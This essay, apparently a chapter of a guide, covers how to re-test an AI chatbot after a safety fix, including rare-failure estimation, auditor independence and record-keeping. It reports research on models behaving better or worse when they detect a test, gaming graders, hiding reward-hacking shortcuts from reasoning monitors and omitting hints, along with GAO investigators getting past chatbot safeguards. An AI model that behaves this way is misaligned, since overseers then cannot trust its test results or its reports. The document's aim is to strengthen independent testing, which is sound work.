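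For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these rates are −9.2 and −6.9, so the logarithm for ten times as many prompts is three-quarters as large. If the pattern holds, it will be −5.2 for 10,000 prompts and −3.9 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then fail about 2% of the time, although a tester who tried each of the first 1,000 once would probably have seen no failures.

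Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a company of a problem, but not to confirm that a fix has halved the rate of harmful responses. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Most of the experiments used the model's own word probabilities, which consumer apps do not show.

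Other methods concentrate on replies that seem to be heading towards the failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the model to find unfinished replies that look likely to end badly, and run more samples from those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. They tested this only on very small models, and only for the chance of producing a particular word or part of a word. They also found that the best method depends on whether it is worse to overestimate the probability or to underestimate it. For a failure that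 could kill someone, overestimating is safer.

An outsider can use a rough version of the same idea if the product lets her return to a saved point in a conversation. In the invented case, the researcher might run 1,000 conversations and find that the chatbot starts to agree that the girl is a burden in 20 of them, or 2%. She continues each of those 20 conversations 100 times and gets ten goodbye letters in 2,000 attempts, or 0.5%. Multiplying 2% by 0.5% gives an estimated rate of one letter per 10,000 conversations. This takes 3,000 runs, whereas 30,000 complete conversations would have produced only about three letters. But her estimate is based on only 20 conversations, and it leaves out any letter that the chatbot might write without first agreeing that the girl is a burden.

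## Could the system behave well only because it is being tested?

Clean test runs are informative only if the product behaves the same way in ordinary use, so a re-test has to rule out good behaviour that depends on the presence of a tester. The company may treat the tester's account, or prompts that have appeared in the press, differently from other accounts and prompts. The model may detect the test and respond differently. Or training may have taught the model to give answers that score well when graded, without changing what it does elsewhere.

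### Special treatment by the company

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product built to pass a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emission controls fully only during a test, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference between test and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

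The case shows that a company can do this, and that repeating the official test would never have revealed it. The case is not evidence that any AI company has done the same.

A system may also treat testers differently from other users without anyone intending it. After the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested Grok and three other chatbots in 2026, Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, pointed out that the investigators had used a paid American account. It said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). If so, a tester who used a paid account before a fix and a free one afterwards might record an improvement that came entirely from the change of account.

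A tester can check for special treatment by holding the same conversations on accounts that the company knows about and on accounts that it doesn't. If the harm occurred in 2% of runs on the known accounts and 10% on the others, about 135 runs on each set of accounts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two sets must match in age, country, payment plan and history, or SpaceXAI's objection will apply. Similarly, the tester can compare results on prompts that the company has already seen with results on held-out cases.

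### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 collections, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of nine models, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with software tools. On plain chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, a little below the 0.81 that two human reviewers scored.

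Those models are now old, and the study measured whether they could recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. Asking whether a conversation is a test can also raise the suspicion that it is one, and all nine models answered "test" too often.

More recent studies look for unprompted suspicion of a test in a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. In a study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" with the same models in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned a possible test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The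 real cases help check the measure, because they show how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one.

Newer models seem to be more aware of when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was also much more aware than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on how far this affected its results is mixed, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that the outside testing group Apollo Research gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow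 more capable*.

If a new version of a system detects signs of a test more often than the old one did, its test results can improve even though its behaviour in ordinary use has not. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2% of runs when it detects signs of a test and in 10% when it does not. If the old version detects them in 20% of test runs and the new one in 80%, the measured failure rate falls from 8.4% to 3.6%. In ordinary use, where neither version detects such signs, both still fail 10% of the time.

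A tester can partly correct for this by reporting how often each version writes that it suspects a test, and by comparing failure rates among the runs in which it doesn't. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it mentions no suspicion may be the ones with the least alarming prompts.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The usual fear is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found this pattern in a 2025 experiment. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, in which a model withheld or distorted relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

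The trained models also referred more explicitly to being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed references to a test from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added some, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. OpenAI therefore warned that greater awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement.

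Awareness of being tested probably does not explain most of the thirtyfold fall. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, o3's voiced awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If those figures cover the same tests, o3 voiced suspicion far too rarely to explain the fall, though it may have suspected a test more often without saying so.

In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". Longterm Wiki reports that the share of test runs in which the model voiced suspicion fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on what the researchers suppressed, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The model still mostly behaved well, but a tester who relied on the original score would have put the failure rate at zero.

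Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, however. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models heeded the warning in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of the runs in which they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in their working material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. These two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and Hsu and Arnesen describe their matching of test cases to real ones as approximate.

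Changing a system's belief about whether it is being tested sometimes has little effect on its behaviour, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 additional evidence that its hacking target was real.

A re-test may therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a tester can't assume which. Comparisons may be more reliable than absolute rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But six models are a small sample for that claim, and the comparison fails when versions differ in how aware they are of being tested, as with the 8.4% and 3.6% in the invented example.

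### Models that side with their grader

During training, another program, called the grader, usually scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed only to improve ability, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the reverse was true in the other's. The researchers then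 gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the answer it expected the testers to like.

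The result does not show that the released o3 behaves this way, because OpenAI took these versions from a run without safety training. The experiments also focused on programming tasks, where models get the most practice at being graded. But the finding suggests another reason retraining can produce a narrow fix. If a program marks down bad answers about goodbye letters, the chatbot may learn only which answers score well in conversations that look like the training exercises.

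A system can also behave badly only when it is being tested. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the result, nicknamed Hacker Opus, as no worse than the ordinary model on requests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. It refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot unless the prompt stated that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A tester who used only ordinary conversations would have missed the harmful behaviour.

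The researcher could therefore run the goodbye-letter case twice, once as an ordinary chat and once with a note saying that a program will score the reply. If the chatbot behaves much better or much worse with the note, that would suggest its behaviour depends on the grader. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a capable model may recognise what the note is for.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

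Testers can't always rely on a model's written reasoning as a record of what the model was doing. Google has reported a case in which the reasoning improved while the behaviour got worse. During a small training run, unconnected with any released model, a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

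Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model's reasoning used words connected with them, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the finished work rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

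If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning had risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. OpenAI had seen a similar result in 2025, when it penalised a model for writing about cheating and the model kept cheating without writing about it, as ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent* recounts.

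A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has penalised it. In April 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Later research found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so not all of the omissions were deceptive.

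A persuasive explanation may mislead the reviewer. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records. Other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped.

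In a re-test, the tester should score what the product did, such as whether it wrote the letter, named a hotline or made the image. She learns something if its reasoning reveals a plan to do harm or a suspicion of being tested, but very little if it reveals neither. A chatbot's assurance that it would no longer give the dangerous answer is even weaker evidence, for the same reason that its apology is.

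### Testers the company doesn't know about

The best-known covert tests of chatbots were run by GAO, whose investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the developers, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two attack scenarios. All four applied safeguards, such as refusing some requests, but the investigators got past them in under 12 hours of testing per chatbot.

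The companies did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them. But GAO ran only one test on each chatbot, and it agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the companies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO published the results in November, and by then Google could reply that the tests had involved earlier models.

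Covert testers also risk losing their evidence. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether the removals were deliberate. A tester should save each exchange as it happens.

Covert testing hides the tester's identity from the company, but the model may still recognise a test if the messages read like one, whatever account they come from. Covert cases also stop being secret once the company has to answer for them. For example, OpenAI has already rerun the GAO requests on GPT-6 Astra, so they can no longer be used as a surprise test. thezvi considers that model highly aware of tests, including when its reasoning does not show it, so some of the extra refusals that OpenAI reported might have occurred because the model recognised the requests as tests.

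### Cases taken from real conversations

A company can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from users' conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and more often in traditional tests. The method also helped to predict how often a model would misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate.

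OpenAI has also built tests from incidents involving a model that could work unsupervised for long periods. It found that when the model did better on these tests, it later behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging for re-tests, which also start from a known incident, although the company that reported the result made both the tests and the fix.

Real conversations can still look artificial if a tester has to simulate part of them. When the model being tested uses a tool, such as a program that searches files, another model has to invent the tool's response, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation. A sample of ordinary conversations may also contain none of the rare cases that matter most. Outsiders rarely have access to real conversations unless users donate them.

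### Complaints and incidents after the fix

If a fix works, fewer people should be harmed in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. The tester can compare the improvement in the re-test with the change in complaints and incidents. If failures fell by 80% in the test but complaints did not fall, one of the two measurements is misleading, and evaluation awareness is one possible reason.

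Users have caught faults that a company's tests missed. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 largely because so many people posted examples. The paper proposes permanent systems, modelled partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, through which anyone affected by an AI product can report a problem. An administrator would look for patterns across the reports, such as one kind of complaint becoming more frequent than usual.

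Complaints on social media are a poor substitute, because people share what is funny or outrageous. Dai and colleagues point out that a serious fault affecting a small group may never spread. The girl in the invented case would be unlikely to complain about a chatbot she trusted, and her mother would not have known about the conversations. After a scandal, people can also start reporting things they would previously have ignored, so complaints may rise just after a fix that worked.

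Like Waymo's citations, complaints mean little without a count of the relevant encounters. Suppose a company receives 60 complaints a month about its chatbot's answers to distressed users before a fix and 30 afterwards. If a new age limit has also cut conversations with distressed users from 200,000 a month to 50,000, the complaint rate has doubled, from 3 to 6 per 10,000 conversations. The company could reasonably take credit for the lower total, but it couldn't use that total to claim that the chatbot's answers had improved.

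Incident counts are more reliable when they don't depend on complaints. Austin's school-bus cameras filmed Waymo's cars whether or not a parent noticed them. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a program that scans conversations for the known failure, run the same way before and after the fix. The program misses some failures, and if the company has added a filter, the scan shows only what the filter let through. According to OpenAI, users and their tasks also change over time, which complicates any comparison between models.

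### Looking inside the model

Researchers with full access to a model can look for internal signs that it recognises a test, even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of the model being aware of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned. Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour.

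A company could check a fix with this method by suppressing the signals of test recognition in both the old and new versions and repeating the re-test. If the new version still does much better, test recognition is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the suppression may also change other things. For example, a model may need the idea of "fake or suspicious content" to spot a scam, so it might behave worse without it for reasons unrelated to tests. The company could suppress some unrelated signals to the same degree to see how much damage the procedure does by itself.

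The researchers also have to find the right signals, and they may miss some of the ways a model represents a test. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can do this work on a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT. The researcher in the invented case can use only the app, so she has to rely on undeclared accounts, believable messages and whatever incident figures the company publishes.

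## Who should run a re-test, and how can others check it?

In the invented case, the girl's family asked an outside researcher to run the re-test. The researcher can publish whatever she finds, but she can't see the chatbot's logs or run the January version of the app. The company has access to both, but it has a strong stake in the result.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Legal exposure |
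|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Old versions, logs and live traffic | None | Knows the product best | Bad results may be used against it in court |
| Paid auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Usually strong on technical questions | A client may sue over a damaging report |
| Charity or newsroom | What any user sees | No duty to the company, but has funders to please or a story to sell | Often knows the users well; statistics vary | Account bans, and claims that it broke the terms of use |
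| Government body | What any user sees, unless a law or agreement gives it more | Free of the company, though not of politics | Struggles to hire enough specialists | Low |
| People harmed | Their own records and memories | A personal stake in the result | Know the harm, but rarely know testing | Account bans |

The most important difference between testers is whether they have a contract with the company. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls a tester with such a contract an internal auditor, even if it is a separate firm, and a tester without one an external auditor. By this definition Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's housing ads, is an internal auditor. External auditors choose their own targets and methods, but they struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods.

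### The company's case for testing itself

Only the company can run the faulty product exactly as users encountered it, look up what the filters and staff did, and count how often the failure occurs in ordinary conversations. It can also start within hours, while an outsider is still setting up accounts, and can test without sending users' private chats outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading AI developers, describes a process in which a company's own teams assess the risks and outsiders may then confirm the findings or add expertise, "where appropriate".

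Some companies have also tested themselves candidly. Anthropic's study of its hacking incidents is more detailed than anything an outsider could have produced, and it corrected the company's earlier account.

The objection to a company re-testing its own system is that the company decides what to test, when to stop and whether to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The results can mislead without any dishonesty. Engineers who built a fix will tend to test the cases they meant it to cover. If a company runs several tests and publishes only the most encouraging one, the overall impression may be false even though every figure is accurate.

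An outsider can make even the company's own work better: Anthropic found its fourth incident only while collecting files for METR.

The company should re-test first, because users remain at risk while everyone waits for an outsider. But the final judgement should rest on a second test, in which an outsider chooses the cases, sets the acceptance threshold and scores the answers. The company should supply the old version of the system and the logs for that test.

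### Who pays the auditor?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for checks by outsiders with inside access. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At the next, the auditor works for months, relies mainly on direct evidence, and checks that the model being tested is the one users get. The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and the paper considers them not yet feasible.

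A re-test needs a check that the model tested is the one people use, because users learn nothing from a pass on another version. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Those audits cover many risks, so a re-test of one known failure ought to cost less.

Most auditors' fees come from the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for the next contract. In other industries, auditors often have to treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. That rule would be hard to apply in AI, where there are only a few big developers to work for. Insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, could pay instead, or a regulator could distribute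 money from a levy. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They do recommend that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision, because they think governments can't hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from this arrangement, though their argument about hiring is still plausible.

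Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No company would then pay its own tester directly. But the forum belongs to the companies, so somebody else would have to choose the testers.

### Common Sense Media and ChatGPT for Teens

The re-test of ChatGPT for Teens shows that people can learn little about a tester's independence from a list of its funders. When Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May, it named several philanthropists as funders, along with Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It did not say how much each was giving, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute would meet a 10% or 15% limit.

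Common Sense Media and OpenAI had other ties. In January 2024 they agreed to work together on AI guidelines and educational material for families, as THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024) reported. Two years later they jointly backed a California measure that, according to Common Sense Media, would require independent audits of AI systems for risks to children. An organisation that tests AI products for those risks could benefit from such a law.

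The institute has rules to limit the influence of its funders. It alone is responsible for its standards and results, and its board of advisers excludes current employees and affiliates of funders. It shares its findings with a company before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't approve or edit the report.

The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and told OpenAI to shut teenagers out until independent tests showed that the safety features worked. This gives no sign that OpenAI's funding bought it a lenient rating. A reader might instead suspect bias towards Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media had earlier rated Claude "moderate risk" and ChatGPT "high risk". The ratings alone can't confirm or rule out either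 bias. If the institute released its transcripts and scores, other people could mark the answers themselves, and the funding would matter much less.

The factual review was useful because it revealed OpenAI's objection about the three-hour delay in parental alerts, but this came only after testing had ended. The institute said it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That is hard to reconcile with the launch of the eating disorder alerts about two weeks into the second round. A tester should instead ask the company for a written list of the features, with the date each went live and anything a user must do or wait for before it works.

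OpenAI could probably have settled the argument about alerts from its own records, but its statement to Marketplace said only what "may have" happened. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also suggested a technical issue might have delayed messages, and that OpenAI employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it. A missing alert could mean that the software never flagged the conversation, that an employee decided against telling the parent, or that the message got lost. OpenAI could have looked up which of these happened if the institute gave it the account names, but the institute had no way to look this up itself.

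### What outsiders lack

Outside testers lack a stable product to test, as well as logs. Companies often update their systems without telling testers, so a three-week test may cover two versions. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the pattern of its answers through the API. It can show testers that the model has changed, but not how. A company could solve the problem by announcing every change that might affect safety, and by keeping the faulty version available to approved testers in a secure environment for about a year after an incident. The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI for access to products before and after release, and for the results of its internal safety tests.

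Outside testers also need protection. A company's terms of use may forbid things a tester has to do, such as claiming to be 13 or asking repeatedly for harmful material. One company suspended a government investigator's account after the Government Accountability Office's tests, and a charity has less power to object. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules, report their findings responsibly and not misuse sensitive data. Companies could make such promises now, without a new law, but these would not protect testers from prosecution under laws on illegal images.

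A re-test would no longer be covert if a safe harbour required testers to register their accounts with the company. Brundage and colleagues recognise that special treatment would undermine a test of how a company polices its platform, and they suggest deciding after a dispute whether a tester met the conditions. If the company objected, the lawyer or other outsider who holds the list of the researcher's test accounts could produce it, along with her dated test plan.

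She also needs somewhere to send what she finds. Dai and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on flaw disclosure, meaning ways for outsiders to report faults in AI systems. The paper reviews existing methods and the law, and includes a sample reporting procedure. Flaw disclosure systems mostly handle faults one at a time, as software companies do when they pay people for finding bugs. Dai and colleagues propose public reporting systems that would analyse reports together, with an administrator who decides in advance what pattern will lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A tester can learn the failure conditions from a single detailed report, and can treat a rise in similar reports as a sign that it is time to test again.

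### The record of a re-test

However independent a tester is, other people should be able to check her work. For the invented case, the record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | "Since April, the chatbot no longer helps a distressed 15-year-old write a goodbye letter" |
| Conditions | The table of matched, approximated and missing conditions |
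| Test set and acceptance threshold | The cases, number of runs and pass marks, with proof that they date from before the first run |
| Versions and dates | For every run: the time, the account and its settings, and the app and model version shown |
| Transcripts | Every run in full, including any that broke off |
| Scoring | The instructions to scorers, each scorer's marks, and how far they agreed |
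| Deviations | "Day 9: the company suspended two accounts. I replaced them with new ones." |
| Interests | Who paid, and any ties to the company or the family |
| Company's reply | The full text, its date, and any corrections she made because of it |

Companies seldom promise anything exact, so the researcher should carefully word the claim she is testing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) offered "stronger built-in safety protections for teens", which nobody can test until somebody decides what counts as stronger. The researcher should send the company her wording before she starts, and the company should say then if it thinks it promised less.

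Official advice supports most of this list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers to publish their purpose, method, the version and settings they tested, the uncertainty in their results and any conflicts of interest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define in advance what they are measuring, score every version by the same criteria, and record each change to their method and the reason for it. That guidance mainly covers what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, but these points apply equally to a re-test.

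#### Do the scorers agree?

At least two people should score each answer without seeing each other's marks or knowing which version of the product gave it. Otherwise, a scorer who expects an improvement may score the new version too generously. The researcher should mix the old and new answers and have them scored in a single round, because people's standards can shift over the months between two rounds. Hiding the version won't always work. ChatGPT's answers to teenagers had become about half as long after the launch, so an experienced scorer could have guessed which were which.

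The percentage of answers on which two scorers agree can make their agreement look better than it is. If two people score 200 answers and each marks 20 as harmful, but only ten answers are marked harmful by both, they still agree on 90% of the answers.

| | Second scorer: harmful | Second scorer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First scorer: harmful** | 10 | 10 |
| **First scorer: harmless** | 10 | 170 |

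They gave the same mark to 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%. But most answers were plainly harmless, so two people who each marked 20 at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A common measure called Cohen's kappa shows how far the scorers went beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. Both scorers found harm in the same 5% of answers, and at least one found it in 15%. If the acceptance threshold is 8%, the product passes on the first count and fails on the second.

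The scorers can reduce such disagreements by practising on answers from outside the test and rewriting unclear instructions before scoring begins. A third person can decide any remaining cases, but the record should keep the original marks. Even experts will still disagree on some answers, as the doctors who rated the SIM-VAIL conversations did, and readers need to know how much the scorers disagreed.

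At least three experts reviewed the answer to each mental health prompt in the Youth AI Safety Institute's ChatGPT assessment, but the institute did not calculate how much they agreed. It could still do so if it kept their separate marks.

#### Checking a secret test set

The researcher can't publish her held-out cases without making them useless for the next round, but readers have no reason to trust a test they can't see. She can solve this problem with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string.

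The tester puts the cases, scoring instructions and threshold in one file, adds a long random password so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents, and publishes the file's hash before her first run. Afterwards she gives the file to an independent checker, who recalculates the hash. If the hashes match, she has not altered the test to suit the results. She must also state publicly how many tests she has planned. Otherwise she could publish hashes for five tests and reveal only the one that gave the answer she wanted.

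To judge whether the test was fair, which the hash can't show, the checker has to read the cases, compare a random sample of transcripts with their marks, and perhaps write new cases from the same recipe to see whether the failure rate is similar. The public can see the recipe, the number of cases of each kind and a few invented examples. The Canadian advice recommends this kind of description for sensitive test sets, with fuller access for trusted bodies such as government institutes. It also suggests comparing results on published and withheld cases. If a product does much better on the published ones, its developer may have trained on them.

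The withheld cases can end up in training data too. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default, so a tester who doesn't change the settings may be giving OpenAI her test cases to train on. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. A covert tester can't ask for that without revealing herself, but she can opt out of training in the account settings and note this as a difference from the original conditions. If the product fails, she should send the company the transcripts it needs to fix the problem and write new cases to replace the ones she has disclosed.

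### When a result expires

After Common Sense Media published its November 2025 report on chatbots and mental health, Meta replied that the tests took place before it introduced "important updates to make AI safer for teens" (Education Week, 2025). A company that updates its product every few weeks can give this reply to almost any test.

The reply may be true, but after a failed test, users should assume that the danger remains until somebody repeats the test and gets a better result. Meta could have named the updates and published new results for the same prompts, or invited the testers to try again. A pass, unlike a failure, loses its value once the company changes something that could bring the problem back, because it is evidence about the version that was tested.

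Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse when one of them changes. They admit that nobody has agreed how big a change has to be. For the invented case, reasonable triggers would be:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The company replaces or retrains the model | The whole re-test, with new held-out cases |
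| It changes the instructions, a filter or a staff procedure | The original case and its rewordings, then the rest if the results have moved |
| It adds a feature, such as voice or a longer memory | The failure conditions with the feature switched on |
| The users change, for instance because the app opens to younger children or in a new country | Cases with users of that kind, in their language |
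| Reports of similar failures rise, relative to use | The original case, and new cases based on the reports |
| Three months pass with no announced change | The original case and a sample of the others |

The three months are a matter of judgement, but there has to be some limit because companies don't announce every change.

A small weekly check can reveal unannounced changes to the product. The researcher could send the same 100 published prompts every week and count how many answers name a hotline. If the usual figure is 60%, chance alone will typically move it by about five points, so a drop to 40% would almost certainly mean something had changed. She should ignore small movements, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give two or three false alarms a year. It doesn't matter much if the company has seen these prompts, since she uses them only to decide when to run the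 full test.

### What the people harmed are owed

The people a product has harmed often include some who never used it, such as the women whose pictures other people gave to Grok, or the girl's mother. All of them should have a say in what counts as the same failure, because a company will naturally define it as the thing it fixed. In the invented case, the company might test only whether the chatbot writes a goodbye letter. The girl may feel that the worst part was the week when it told her not to burden her mother, and that she would never have asked for the letter otherwise. A new version that refuses to write the letter but still encourages her to stay silent would pass the company's test, but she would not consider the problem solved. Similarly, a woman whose classmates were passing round a private image could say that X's curbs on Grok's public output had not solved the problem.

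That doesn't mean the family should run the test or decide whether the product has passed. They may want a guarantee that no number of runs could provide, or be so angry with the company that no result would satisfy them. The researcher can ask them to describe what went wrong and comment on the draft cases, then record which of their suggestions she did not follow and why. She should ask the girl as well as her parents, and accept it if any of them would rather not think about it again.

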